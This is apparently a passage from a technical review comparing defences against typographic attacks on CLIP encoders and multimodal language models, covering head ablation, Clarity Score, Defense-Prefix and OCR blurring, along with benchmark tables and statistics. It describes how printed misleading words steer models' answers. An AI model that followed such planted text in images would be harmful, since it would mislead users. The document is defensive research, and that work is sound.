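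These results fit a wider doubt about sparse dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at or near random values. These restricted versions came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on targeted edits of the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores do not prove training found the model's own features. Vision encoders may differ, but interpretable example images are also weak evidence that the transcoder's features were necessary.

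The trained features may be more useful for locating text within a picture. Individual features distinguished text patches from others with a score of 0.74 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. Each head's average text direction scored only 0.37 to 0.65, apparently because features for different words cancel out when averaged. A version of the gate that used this average direction to mute single patches did not restore accuracy under attack.

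In another control, the researchers left blank the edge that normally carries text in the text-attribution images. The score still ranked ViT-B's heads almost as well as it did with real words, with a correlation of about 0.55. In ViT-B, then, the score partly finds heads that attend to unusual borders, and these overlap with the heads that read text. In ViT-H, edges without any script gave a correlation of at most 0.18, compared with 0.35 for real words, so the score depends much more on the text in that model.

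### When the photographs share a few words

The Clarity Score assumes that pictures with text have little else in common. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the pictures also share the same words. They printed text from vocabularies of different sizes on 2,500 photographs and ranked the heads again. They also calculated the similarities with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The table shows how the scores correlate with each head's measured effect, with ViT-B first and ViT-H second.

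| Added text | Similarity from CLIP | Similarity from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.21 |
| One word | 0.48 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.23 |
| Five words | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.28 |
| 100 words | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.31 |

With five words, the ranking became useless in ViT-H and nearly so in ViT-B. The top images for a reading feature now carry the same word, and CLIP gives them similar vectors because it reads the word too, which is the very behavior the method is meant to suppress. The feature therefore looks as clear as one for Siamese cats, and the method doesn't select its head. The same top images remained informative when their similarity was measured with DINOv2, which had no captions from which to learn what words mean.

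An attacker can't exploit this directly, since the model's owner picks the photographs for scoring. But the scoring could still go wrong by accident in collections where the same few words recur, such as X-rays marked "R" and "L" or product photographs from a single brand. Calculating the similarities with DINOv2 would be a sensible precaution there, though it would make the ranking slightly worse on photographs without added text.

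## Results on the same models: attacks resisted, accuracy kept, reading lost

Most groups chose their own encoders and label lists to test their defence, so a gain of 15 points in one paper isn't necessarily better than a gain of 10 in another. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the widest comparison on shared encoders, using five OpenCLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B. They compared their two ways of choosing heads with Defense-Prefix (the learned token in the text prompt) and Dyslexify (the searched set of ablated heads).

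### Averages over five encoders

The table shows object accuracy averaged over ViT-B, L, H, G and bigG. The last two rows use static muting.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited-in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
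| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

On RTA-100, the largest set of real photographs here, text attribution recovers 15.7 points, the Dyslexify rerun 11.0 and Defense-Prefix 8.5. Compared with Dyslexify's originally published figures, text attribution leads by only 2.3 points on RTA-100 and trails by 0.6 on PAINT. Liu and colleagues print those figures but leave them out when marking the best results, because Dyslexify used more data and its own test protocol.

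Average clean accuracy falls by at most one point under every defence. But ImageNet-100 is not a neutral test of this, because Defense-Prefix trains on its photographs and Dyslexify uses them to choose which heads to switch off. Liu and colleagues give no clean results for other collections, such as car models or satellite images, where PAINT lost the most accuracy.

They also plot clean accuracy against average accuracy on the three real sets and draw the Pareto frontier, the line through all results that no other result beats on both measures. Seven of its eight points are their own variants. But the plot mixes encoders, so it compares a defended ViT-H with a defended ViT-bigG. According to the paper's figures for single encoders, all eight points come from these two models, so the frontier is of little use to someone using ViT-B or ViT-L.

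### Where the order changes

One of the older defences beats both new selections in five of the twenty combinations of encoder and attack set, four of them on ViT-L.

| Encoder and test | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify, rerun | Clarity Score | Text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, RTA-100 | 62.9% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L, Disentangling | 77.2% | 60.6% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| ViT-L, PAINT | 71.8% | 79.6% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
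| ViT-L, edited-in text | 71.6% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| ViT-G, PAINT | 66.0% | 74.8% | 72.7% | 73.6% |

On ViT-H, by contrast, the better of the two selections beats the best older defence by 9 to 19 points on every attack set. Much of the average lead comes from this one encoder. Without ViT-H, text attribution averages 69.6% on RTA-100, compared with 68.6% for the original Dyslexify.

Which of the two selections does better also depends on the test set. On Disentangling with ViT-bigG, the Clarity Score reaches 83.1%, while text attribution reaches 66.9%, slightly below the original Dyslexify's 68.3%. On the edited-in text with the same encoder, text attribution does better, with 80.3% against 75.2%. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the two scores. In a separate test on held-out attacked images, the combination gained 18.6 points on ViT-B, where the Clarity Score alone gained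 19.1, and 16.1 points on ViT-H, where each score alone gained about 15. With fewer photographs for scoring, the combination did worse on ViT-H, so they recommend it only when both scores are computed from enough data.

### Three sets of figures for Dyslexify

The researchers who developed the new methods ran this comparison themselves. This is normal in the field, but it means the comparison depends on how well they reran Dyslexify. They had already rerun it for their July paper, so most cells in the table give three values: the original result, the July rerun and the November rerun, in that order.

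| Encoder | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3 / 67.9 / 67.9 | 85.0 / 83.9 / 83.9 | 72.7 / 69.9 / 69.9 |
| ViT-L | 71.0 / 66.6 / 69.3 | 60.6 / 68.9 / 60.6 | 76.4 / 72.8 / 79.6 |
| ViT-H | 68.3 / 66.1 / 66.1 | 72.2 / 53.9 / 53.9 | 70.9 / 68.9 / 68.9 |
| ViT-G | 62.0 / 67.0 / 59.9 | 67.2 / 75.6 / 64.4 | 71.8 / 77.7 / 74.8 |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9 / 67.5 / 67.5 | 68.3 / 55.6 / 55.6 | 69.1 / 61.2 / 61.2 |

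The worst case is ViT-H on Disentangling, where the rerun reaches 53.9% and the original 72.2%, a gap of 33 photographs out of 180. The reruns also differ from each other. On ViT-G, the July run beats the original on all three sets, while the November run falls below it on two.

A likely cause is the amount of data. For the July rerun, Liu and colleagues calculated Dyslexify's attention scores from 0.1% of ImageNet's training photographs, or about 1,280 images, to match the amount their own method used. Hufe and colleagues had searched with all of ImageNet-100's training photographs. If the rerun also measured accuracy on so few images, the permitted loss of one percentage point was about 13 photographs, and chance could easily stop the search too early or too late. Because the search never revises a decision, an early mistake affects every later step. Hufe and colleagues claim that a much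 smaller random sample gives nearly the same heads and comparable protection, but they don't say how small. The results on ViT-H and ViT-bigG are evidence against extending this claim to a sample of 1,280.

The November table also mixes two versions of the small sets. The percentages for Defense-Prefix and the Dyslexify rerun fit the July counts of 180 and 103 photographs, while those for the undefended encoders and the new selections fit the November counts of 160 and 110. The methods were evidently tested on slightly different pictures. On Disentangling, this probably puts the new selections at a disadvantage, because undefended encoders average 51.3% on the version with 180 photographs and 45.6% on the version with 160.

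The July paper is more consistent on this point, since all the rows that Liu and colleagues produced themselves fit the same counts. Its method with random directions averages 71.7% on RTA-100, 78.7% on Disentangling, 74.7% on PAINT and 77.0% on the edited-in text. It beats the July rerun of Dyslexify by 4 to 11 points and the original Dyslexify figures by 2.5 to 8. Average clean accuracy is 81.0%, the same as with the original Dyslexify. These results are better evidence for the approach than the November table, and they come from the method that needs fewer resources.

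### What the small sets can settle

For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* photographs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±2.8 points for the 1,000 photographs of RTA-100, ±7.1 points for 160 photographs and ±8.6 points for 110. Many of the differences on PAINT are well within this range.

Liu and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for the gain over the undefended encoder by resampling the test photographs with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the gain each time. For the Clarity Score, 19 of the 20 gains remain statistically significant after a correction for testing twenty combinations at once. On RTA-100, for example, ViT-H gains 21.8 points, with an interval from 19.0 to 24.6. The exception is ViT-L on PAINT, where the gain is 6.4 points and the interval runs from −2.7 to 15.5.

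These intervals establish that muting helps. They do not show which defence is better, because that depends on the photographs where two defences give different results. If only defence A is right on *b* photographs and only defence B on *c*, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

On RTA-100 with ViT-L, the Dyslexify rerun beats text attribution by 16 photographs. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 100 photographs, the standard error of that lead is 10 photographs, so the lead could be chance. Neither paper reports how many photographs each method gets right that the other gets wrong. Averaging over five encoders reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because all five are tested on the same photographs.

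By this standard, the lead on ViT-H is real. The order on ViT-L is uncertain, and changing how the sets are weighted can reverse it. If each of the three real sets counts equally, Defense-Prefix is best with 70.6%, ahead of the Dyslexify rerun at 69.8%. If each photograph counts equally, Dyslexify leads with 68.9% and Defense-Prefix comes last with 65.6%.

### Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix on ViT-L

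Hufe and colleagues made their own comparison on ViT-L. They trained Defense-Prefix on attacked ImageNet-100 photographs for six passes through the data.

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
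| Aircraft, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Liu and colleagues later found the same order on all three attack sets, with Defense-Prefix scoring 62.9% on RTA-100 and 77.2% on Disentangling. Their agreement makes the result somewhat more credible, since each group had its own method to promote. The ranking also depends heavily on the test, as Defense-Prefix is 22 points ahead on Disentangling but 9 points behind on RTA-100.

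Accuracy on clean images supports the suspicion about ImageNet-100. The prefix raises accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet-100 and lowers it by 3.4 points on aircraft, almost a tenth of the encoder's original accuracy there. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the prefix learned something about the hundred ImageNet-100 classes during training, as well as the defence. Dyslexify loses less accuracy than the prefix on aircraft but more on food.

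### Running times

Hufe and colleagues timed both methods on one H200 graphics processor, using the whole ImageNet-100 training set. The last column gives the time Liu and colleagues needed in July to score the heads using 1,280 photographs on an A100, an older processor.

| Encoder | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Scoring with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 7.5 seconds |
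| ViT-L | 6.4 hours | 6.5 hours | 14.0 seconds |
| ViT-H | 11.0 hours | 6.7 hours | 24.0 seconds |

On ViT-H, the July method's scoring was about a thousand times faster than Dyslexify's search, even on slower hardware. Much of the difference comes from using fewer photographs. The comparison also leaves out any time spent calibrating the cutoff, although the July method works with a default.

The older methods differ more in the memory they need than in the time they take. Dyslexify fits on a single 24 GB card for all five encoders. Training the prefix on a card of that size fails for any encoder larger than ViT-L, because training has to store intermediate results to calculate gradients.

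Liu and colleagues give formulas instead of running times for the November method. They count one run of the encoder per training image for their own method, and one run per image for each head for Dyslexify. The formulas exaggerate the gap because Dyslexify's search normally stops long before it has tested every head, and because its training set is about a tenth the size of ImageNet, on which the transcoder trains. One pass through ImageNet takes about 1.28 million runs of the encoder, roughly as many as Dyslexify needs to test six heads on clean and attacked photographs, and training the transcoder takes additional computation.

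All these costs arise once per encoder. Afterwards the prefix, Dyslexify and static muting add practically nothing to the time per image.

### Defences that nobody has rerun

The comparison on the five encoders omits the 2022 projection, PAINT's weight averaging, and the sparse-autoencoder steering of Joseph and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite code availability as the reason for leaving out the steering method. The comparison also omits Wang and colleagues' mirrored images, although that method beat the prefix on the older model.

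Azuma and Matsui ran the only matched test of the projection and PAINT, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On real labels, the projection and Defense-Prefix performed almost equally well, and PAINT was clearly behind. Text attribution beat Defense-Prefix in the other comparison, but on a different encoder, so the two results together don't establish that it would also beat the projection.

This does not work, because the prefix performs differently on different encoders. Compared with the undefended July figures, which are consistent with the same number of photographs, its gain on Disentangling is 32 points on ViT-B, 26 on ViT-L, 21 on ViT-H and less than 2 on ViT-G and ViT-bigG. On RTA-100 the gain is steadier, between 7 and 10 points. It is unknown whether a projection or an averaged encoder would hold up better on the large models. PAINT reports that averaging worked better on larger models in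 its general tests, which is some reason to rerun it.

### How often the written word still wins

Liu and colleagues published attack success rates for their own method in July. The table below gives averages over the five encoders before and after muting. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Test | Object | Written word | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 55.1% → 71.7% | 38.0% → 17.4% | 6.9% → 11.0% |
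| Disentangling | 51.3% → 78.7% | 47.5% → 20.9% | 1.1% → 0.4% |
| PAINT | 54.8% → 74.7% | 38.2% → 16.5% | 7.0% → 8.8% |
| Edited-in text | 57.7% → 77.0% | 34.0% → 10.1% | 8.2% → 12.9% |

Muting removes more than half of the successful attacks on every set and 70% of those with edited-in text. About one in six attacks with notes still succeeds on RTA-100, and one in five on Disentangling. The worst result is for ViT-L on Disentangling, where the attack still succeeds in 31.1% of cases.

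On Disentangling, almost every wrong answer is the written word, both before and after muting, so object accuracy and attack success add up to nearly 100%. On RTA-100 and the images with edited-in text, muting increases the number of answers that are neither the object nor the word. This is still progress for a system that must avoid obeying an attacker, but it is less useful for one that has to name the object.

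Liu and colleagues do not report these rates for the rival defences, Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, in either paper. For the November selections, they say only that attack success fell in step with the gains in object accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether defences with the same accuracy differ in how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

### Blurring the text before the encoder sees it

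At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a defence that ignores the encoder's interior. A text detector, PaddleOCR, marks the regions with writing. A program then applies a Gaussian blur to each region, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight of a neighbour at distance *r* is proportional to

$$e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is 25 pixels and the averaging window is 51 pixels wide. A pixel 25 pixels from the centre still has 61% of the central pixel's weight, so the result is close to a plain average over the window, which erases letters of ordinary size.

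The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with a printed wrong word.

| Encoder | No defence | Dyslexify | Blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% | 67.86% |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% | 74.30% |
| ViT-H | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% | 80.00% |
| ViT-G | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% | 78.48% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% | 80.52% |

Blurring beats Dyslexify at every model size, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and by 10.8 on ViT-G. It also loses less accuracy on clean photographs, staying within 0.3 points of the original for all five encoders. Wang and colleagues' mirrored images also did little harm to ordinary recognition.

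Even with the blur, accuracy stays 4 to 6 points below that on clean photographs. The remaining loss more likely comes from the word and the blurred patch covering parts of the object than from the detector missing many words. If the detector were missing many words, Dyslexify should reduce the effect of some of them, and the two defences together should do better than the blur alone. The combination does better only on ViT-H, by 0.02 points.

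Hufe and colleagues reply that the detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify edits a model once and adds no time afterwards. How much this matters depends on how long detection takes compared with the encoder, which they did not report, but it may be decisive for a service that classifies billions of pictures. They also argue that blurring reveals nothing about why the encoder fails, while their method shows that knowledge of a model's parts can lead directly to a working repair. This is a good reason to do the research, but it gives somebody who only wants a robust classifier no reason to prefer the weaker defence.

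A better argument for editing the encoder would be that the blur depends on the text detector. An attacker could look for writing that CLIP reads but PaddleOCR misses. The test used printed words in three common typefaces, which suits a text detector. Blurring is the strongest published defence on printed words, but it has not been tested on real handwritten notes. Hufe and colleagues did not try it on RTA-100, PAINT or Disentangling, which contain such notes, and Liu and colleagues left it out of both their comparisons.

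### How much reading Dyslexify removes

Hufe and colleagues used IIIT5K, the set of cropped word photographs, to measure how much reading their ablation removes. In the small-lexicon version each picture comes with 50 candidate words, and in the medium version with 1,000. The relative loss is the share of the original accuracy that disappears. For ViT-B with the small lexicon it is

$$\frac{55.5-25.0}{55.5}\approx 55\%$$

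| Encoder | Small lexicon | Relative loss | Medium lexicon | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 55% | 29.2% → 11.4% | 61% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 46% | 35.8% → 15.3% | 57% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 19% | 35.0% → 26.4% | 25% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 21% | 37.3% → 27.3% | 27% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 27% | 45.1% → 29.4% | 35% |

The loss is larger with the medium lexicon in every encoder, presumably because telling a word from 999 others takes more precise information about its letters. Only the change within each encoder is meaningful here. Materzyńska and colleagues reported 69.4% for OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 with 1,000 candidates, more than twice the 29.2% for the unedited ViT-B in this table. The prompts or the treatment of the candidates must therefore have differed, as well as the models.

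All the edited encoders can still read to some extent. Even ViT-B picks the right word from 50 in a quarter of cases, compared with 2% by guessing. This agrees with the attack results, in which some typographic attacks still succeed. The paper's term for the edited models, "dyslexic", is therefore more accurate than "illiterate" would be.

More surprisingly, the model that lost more of its reading ability was not better protected. After the ablation, a printed word lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 8 points in both ViT-B and ViT-H, but ViT-B lost 55% of its reading ability and ViT-H only 19%. The share of heads switched off doesn't explain the difference, because it is similar in the two models (reported as 5.6% and 6.2%). One possible reason is that a faint trace of the letters is enough to choose among 50 words when a cropped word is the only thing in the picture, yet too weak to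 outweigh an object. The larger encoders may keep such a trace in heads that the search left on. If so, the loss of reading depends partly on which heads a method picks, and a search that also checked reading accuracy, which nobody has tried, might find sets that reduce the loss.

We don't know how much reading ability is lost with the methods that lead the comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in November that muting these heads sacrifices legitimate reading, but they leave measuring the loss to future work, and the July paper doesn't test it either. These methods protect ViT-H much better than Dyslexify does, but they may or may not remove more of its reading ability. Defense-Prefix is the only method in the comparison whose effect on reading is clear without a test. It leaves the image vector unchanged, so the model can still read as well as before when a query omits the prefix.

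### Scrambled letters and the limits of muting heads

It would be convenient if a defence could mute a misleading note and keep the title of a book. An experiment in the November paper suggests that attention heads are the wrong place to look for this distinction. Liu and colleagues repeated the text-attribution scoring with scrambled letters in place of the printed words and compared the two rankings of heads with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a head's two ranks and *n* the number of heads, then

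$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The value is 1 for identical rankings. With five heads, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Head scores from words and from scrambled letters correlated at 0.978 in ViT-B and 0.794 in ViT-H. Scores from scrambled letters were slightly better at predicting which heads matter in an attack. Their ranking correlated with the measured effect of muting each head at 0.62 in ViT-B and 0.39 in ViT-H, compared with 0.57 and 0.35 for real words. A patch of texture in the same place reached only 0.37 in ViT-B, and in ViT-H every border without script did even worse. The score therefore identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read.

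The Clarity Score gave a similar result. Adding scrambled letters to the scoring photographs raised its correlation with the measured effect in ViT-H from 0.28 to 0.40, while adding five real words reduced it to zero. Scrambled letters have no meaning for CLIP to group the pictures by, so the reading features are easier to identify.

This indifference to meaning has an advantage. An attacker who changes the word or the typeface is still using writing, and Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks stay within what the selected heads cover. They expect more trouble from text that hardly looks like ordinary script, for example with extreme warping or very low contrast. (They also list handwriting as untested, although their three sets of real photographs consist largely of handwritten notes.)

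A head that responds to any writing cannot distinguish hostile text from useful text. Hufe and colleagues saw this in the ViT-B head with the highest attention score when they used its total attention to the patches to detect attacked images. Given one attacked and one ordinary photograph, the attacked one had the higher value 88.7% of the time. But incidental writing in ordinary photographs, such as a watermark, also raises this value.

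A linear classifier trained for the same task separated the two sets perfectly. But it had learned the look of the added print, and it classified many photographs with real signs and labels as free of text. It would presumably miss a real note too.

Static muting switches the reading heads off for both the note and the book title. The gate has the same problem, because a book title can raise a head's output just as a note does. Finer units would not help either, because a single feature that responds to the word "pen" and not to "shark" still responds to "pen" on a box of pens as well as on a frisbee.

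Whether a word is misleading depends on how it relates to the object and to the user's question. CLIP's image encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so no edit inside the encoder can take the question into account. The decision to read or ignore the text has to be made outside it, either by a user who chooses between the edited and original encoders or by a later component that has information about the task. Recent benchmarks for multimodal language models test this decision directly by requiring a model to use the text in some pictures and ignore it in others.

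## 2026: Edited encoders inside multimodal language models

Misleading words in an image also often fool LVLMs, even though the language model receives the question along with the picture and could in principle read a sign only when asked about it. In two papers, Liu and colleagues tested whether switching off the reading heads in these models' vision encoders helps. The benefit was much smaller than in zero-shot classification, and a control experiment raised doubts about whether it depended much on which heads were switched off.

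### How a word reaches the language model

Each model in these tests consists of a vision transformer, a small adapter network and a language model.

1. The patch tokens that cover the note carry information about its letters from layer to layer, and attention heads copy some of it into other patch tokens.
2. The adapter converts the encoder's final patch tokens into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words.
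3. The language model processes these vectors together with the question. Its own attention heads can take information from any of them, including those for the note.

The class token plays no part in this route, and many of these encoders don't have one. Dyslexify and static muting change only what the selected heads write to the class token. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the output of head *i* for token *j*, with *j* = 0 for the class token, and *C* is the set of selected heads, ablating them for the class token gives

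$$z_0\leftarrow z_0+\sum_{i\notin C}r_{i0},\qquad z_j\leftarrow z_j+\sum_{i}r_{ij}\quad(j\geq 1)$$

The patch tokens still receive the output of every head. In later layers they may take slightly different information from the edited class token, but the letters remain in them. For LVLMs, Liu and colleagues therefore used zero ablation, which sets the output of the selected heads to zero for all tokens:

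$$z_j\leftarrow z_j+\sum_{i\notin C}r_{ij}\quad\text{for all } j$$

Even this doesn't erase the word. Suppose the patch with the note starts with one unit of information about the word, and a head copies 0.6 units to the class token, 0.8 back to the same patch and 0.5 to a neighbouring patch.

| Token | Before the layer | No edit | Muted for the class token | Zeroed for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
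| Class token | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch with the note | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Neighbouring patch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Zeroing the head stops it from passing the word to other tokens, but the patch keeps the unit it already had. A classifier that uses only the class token can no longer access this unit, but the language model still receives it through the adapter.

Zeroing a head is also a cruder edit than muting it by making the class token attend only to itself. A muted head still adds the kind of output that later layers normally receive, whereas zeroing removes all of the head's output, including the part that is the same for every picture.

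Choosing the heads is harder without a class token, because the text-attribution score measures what a head copies to one particular token. In July, Liu and colleagues replaced the class token with the first visual token, which covers the top left corner. They reasoned that vision transformers often use redundant patches to store information about the whole image, but they didn't show that the corner patch does this in these encoders. Basile and colleagues had found that in CLIP, the letter head's main direction in the patch tokens matched shapes and landscapes instead of letters, so a head's role for one token may not carry over to the others.

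### A benchmark for reading and ignoring

Liu and colleagues tested on RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Read or Ignore?* because earlier tests rewarded models for ignoring all text. In the paper's opening example, a model should ignore a misleading word when asked whether a car can proceed, but it has to read a sign to report a speed limit of 20 km/h. A model that ignores all text answers the first question correctly but wrongly gives the limit as 60 km/h.

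The benchmark uses photographs from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. These photographs also have object labels from the Open Images collection, so Waseda and colleagues could add questions about objects. Each photograph appears in four versions.

| | No attack text | With attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an object | Name the object | Name the object and ignore the added word |
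| Question about text | Read the sign | Read the sign and ignore the added word |

The object questions come in an open-ended form and a multiple-choice form with four options. A program prints one of the wrong options on the photograph, away from any existing text. The difficulty of the attack depends on how closely that word is related to the correct answer in Open Images' class hierarchy, and closely related words mislead models more. For a traffic sign, "boy" is an easy attack, "house" a medium one and "fire hydrant" a hard one.

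For the text questions, the language model Llama-3 writes a plausible wrong answer. If the signs in a picture show the numbers 617 and 619, for example, the added text might be "300". The program places it away from the text needed to answer the question, because covering that text would make the question impossible even for a person. Attacks closer to the real text are harder.

Many photographs have several object labels, and the benchmark uses the one with the highest CLIP similarity as the correct answer. This is a weakness because CLIP's bias towards text may favour objects whose names already appear in the picture. But all the candidate labels describe something in the photograph, so the bias is more likely to make some questions easier than to make their answers wrong.

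Waseda and colleagues report that recent LVLMs rely too much on written words when a question is about objects, and that suppressing text in general makes models more robust but worse at reading. They say that the trained defences for CLIP don't apply directly to LVLMs because the architectures vary so much. The defences they tested included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, but they did not test encoders with ablated heads.

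### One or two points in two families of models

Liu and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions about objects. In July, the edit raised average accuracy across the three difficulty levels by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 models and by at most 0.2 points in InternVL3.5. On clean images, accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points.

In their paper on sparse transcoders, Liu and colleagues ran the same test, using a transcoder to choose the heads. They trained it on each model's own vision encoder, so the test did not involve the OpenCLIP encoders from the classification tests. Each split has 3,166 questions. The table shows accuracy without the edit and, in brackets, the change in percentage points after zeroing the heads.

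| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 93.7% (+0.7) | 48.0% (+1.8) | 46.5% (+1.1) | 38.6% (+2.1) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% (0.0) | 49.9% (+2.4) | 48.7% (+1.1) | 46.1% (+1.4) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% (+0.3) | 74.1% (+1.7) | 71.3% (+2.2) | 64.5% (+1.6) |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 83.7% (+0.4) | 67.3% (+2.3) | 66.7% (+1.1) | 60.9% (+2.2) |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0% (−0.4) | 55.1% (−0.3) | 47.4% (+0.3) | 36.1% (−0.2) |
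| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% (0.0) | 63.6% (+0.1) | 60.7% (0.0) | 50.3% (−0.1) |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0% (−0.2) | 56.9% (+0.1) | 55.7% (+0.1) | 46.6% (+0.1) |

The edit raised the accuracy of the Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL models by 1 to 2.5 points on every attacked split, but it did not improve InternVL3.5. The gains were small compared with the damage from the attacks. An easy attack lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3 12B by 44.7 points, and the edit restored 2.4 of them, about 5%. Across the attacked splits, the edit restored 2 to 5% of the loss in Gemma-3 and 5 to 14% in Qwen3-VL. By contrast, muting heads had restored about 80% of the loss in the July classification tests with edited-in text.

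Liu and colleagues also selected the heads under favourable conditions, scoring them on attacked images from RIO-Bench itself, apparently separately for each split. This requires no correct answers, but it fits the selection to the printed text used in the test. Someone defending a real system wouldn't have the attacker's images in advance.

### Random heads do almost as well

For Gemma-3 12B, Liu and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 3,166, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

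| Split | No edit | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,000 | 2,996 | 2,986 |
| Easy | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,641 |
| Medium | 1,539 | 1,572 | 1,571 |
| Hard | 1,477 | 1,485 | 1,457 |

On the easy and medium splits, switching off random heads worked as well as switching off the selected ones. On the hard split, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers than switching off random ones, but mostly because switching off the random heads made the model less accurate. The gain over the unedited model was only eight answers. The attack still succeeded about as often as before. On easy questions, Gemma-3 12B gave the attacker's word in 48.4% of cases without an edit, 47.4% with the selected heads off and 47.3% with the random heads off.

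This control makes the July result weaker evidence that the reading heads carry misleading text to the language model. If zeroing random heads from the same layers produces the same one-point rise as zeroing the reading heads, the cause may be something more general, such as a slight reduction in whatever the late layers add. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their selection is superior in LVLMs.

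The control covers only one model, Gemma-3, and uses one random set of heads per split. For the CLIP classifiers, they drew twenty random sets for each encoder and the results varied widely, so another draw on Gemma-3 might do better or worse. They report no such control for Qwen3-VL, where the gains are most consistent, so it is unknown whether the choice of heads matters there.

### What the significance tests measure

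Liu and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where one model is right and the other wrong. If the edited model alone is right on *b* questions and the unedited model alone on *c*, the exact two-sided version gives

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

with 1 as the upper limit. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed answer were equally likely to improve or get worse. If an edit corrects eight answers and spoils two, *p* is 112/1024, or about 0.11.

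They also tested the gated version, which zeroes a selected head only when its output is unusually large. The next table shows the change in correct answers, first for permanent zeroing, then for gated.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | −4 / −2 | +31 / +48 | +33 / +38 | +8 / +18 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +1 / 0 | +67 / +57 | +64 / +51 | +54 / +35 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −2 / +1 | −3 / +1 | +1 / −1 | −2 / 0 |

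For gated zeroing in Gemma-3, *p* is 0.0016 on the easy split and less than 0.0001 on the three attacked splits combined. In Qwen3-VL, *p* is below 10⁻¹³. These gains are very unlikely to come from answers changing at random.

A low *p*-value does not measure the size of a gain, however. In Gemma-3, a net gain of 48 answers with *p* = 0.0016 implies that roughly 220 answers changed, about 135 from wrong to right and almost 90 from right to wrong. The test also doesn't show why the gain occurred. The improvement from permanently zeroing the selected heads was of borderline significance on the easy and medium splits (*p* = 0.06 and 0.05), and zeroing random heads gave the same improvement.

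The evidence that the choice of heads matters in Gemma-3 is weaker still. The selected heads beat the random ones with *p* = 0.03 on the hard split and *p* = 0.05 on the attacked splits combined. If the three splits are independent and there is no real difference, the chance that at least one reaches *p* = 0.03 or lower is almost 9%.

The tests also do not account for differences between full runs of the experiment. Gemma-3 12B gained 2.4 points on the easy split in the larger comparison, but only 1.0 in the later run that supplied these counts. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy varies between runs by up to 0.8 points, which is close to the size of the effect.

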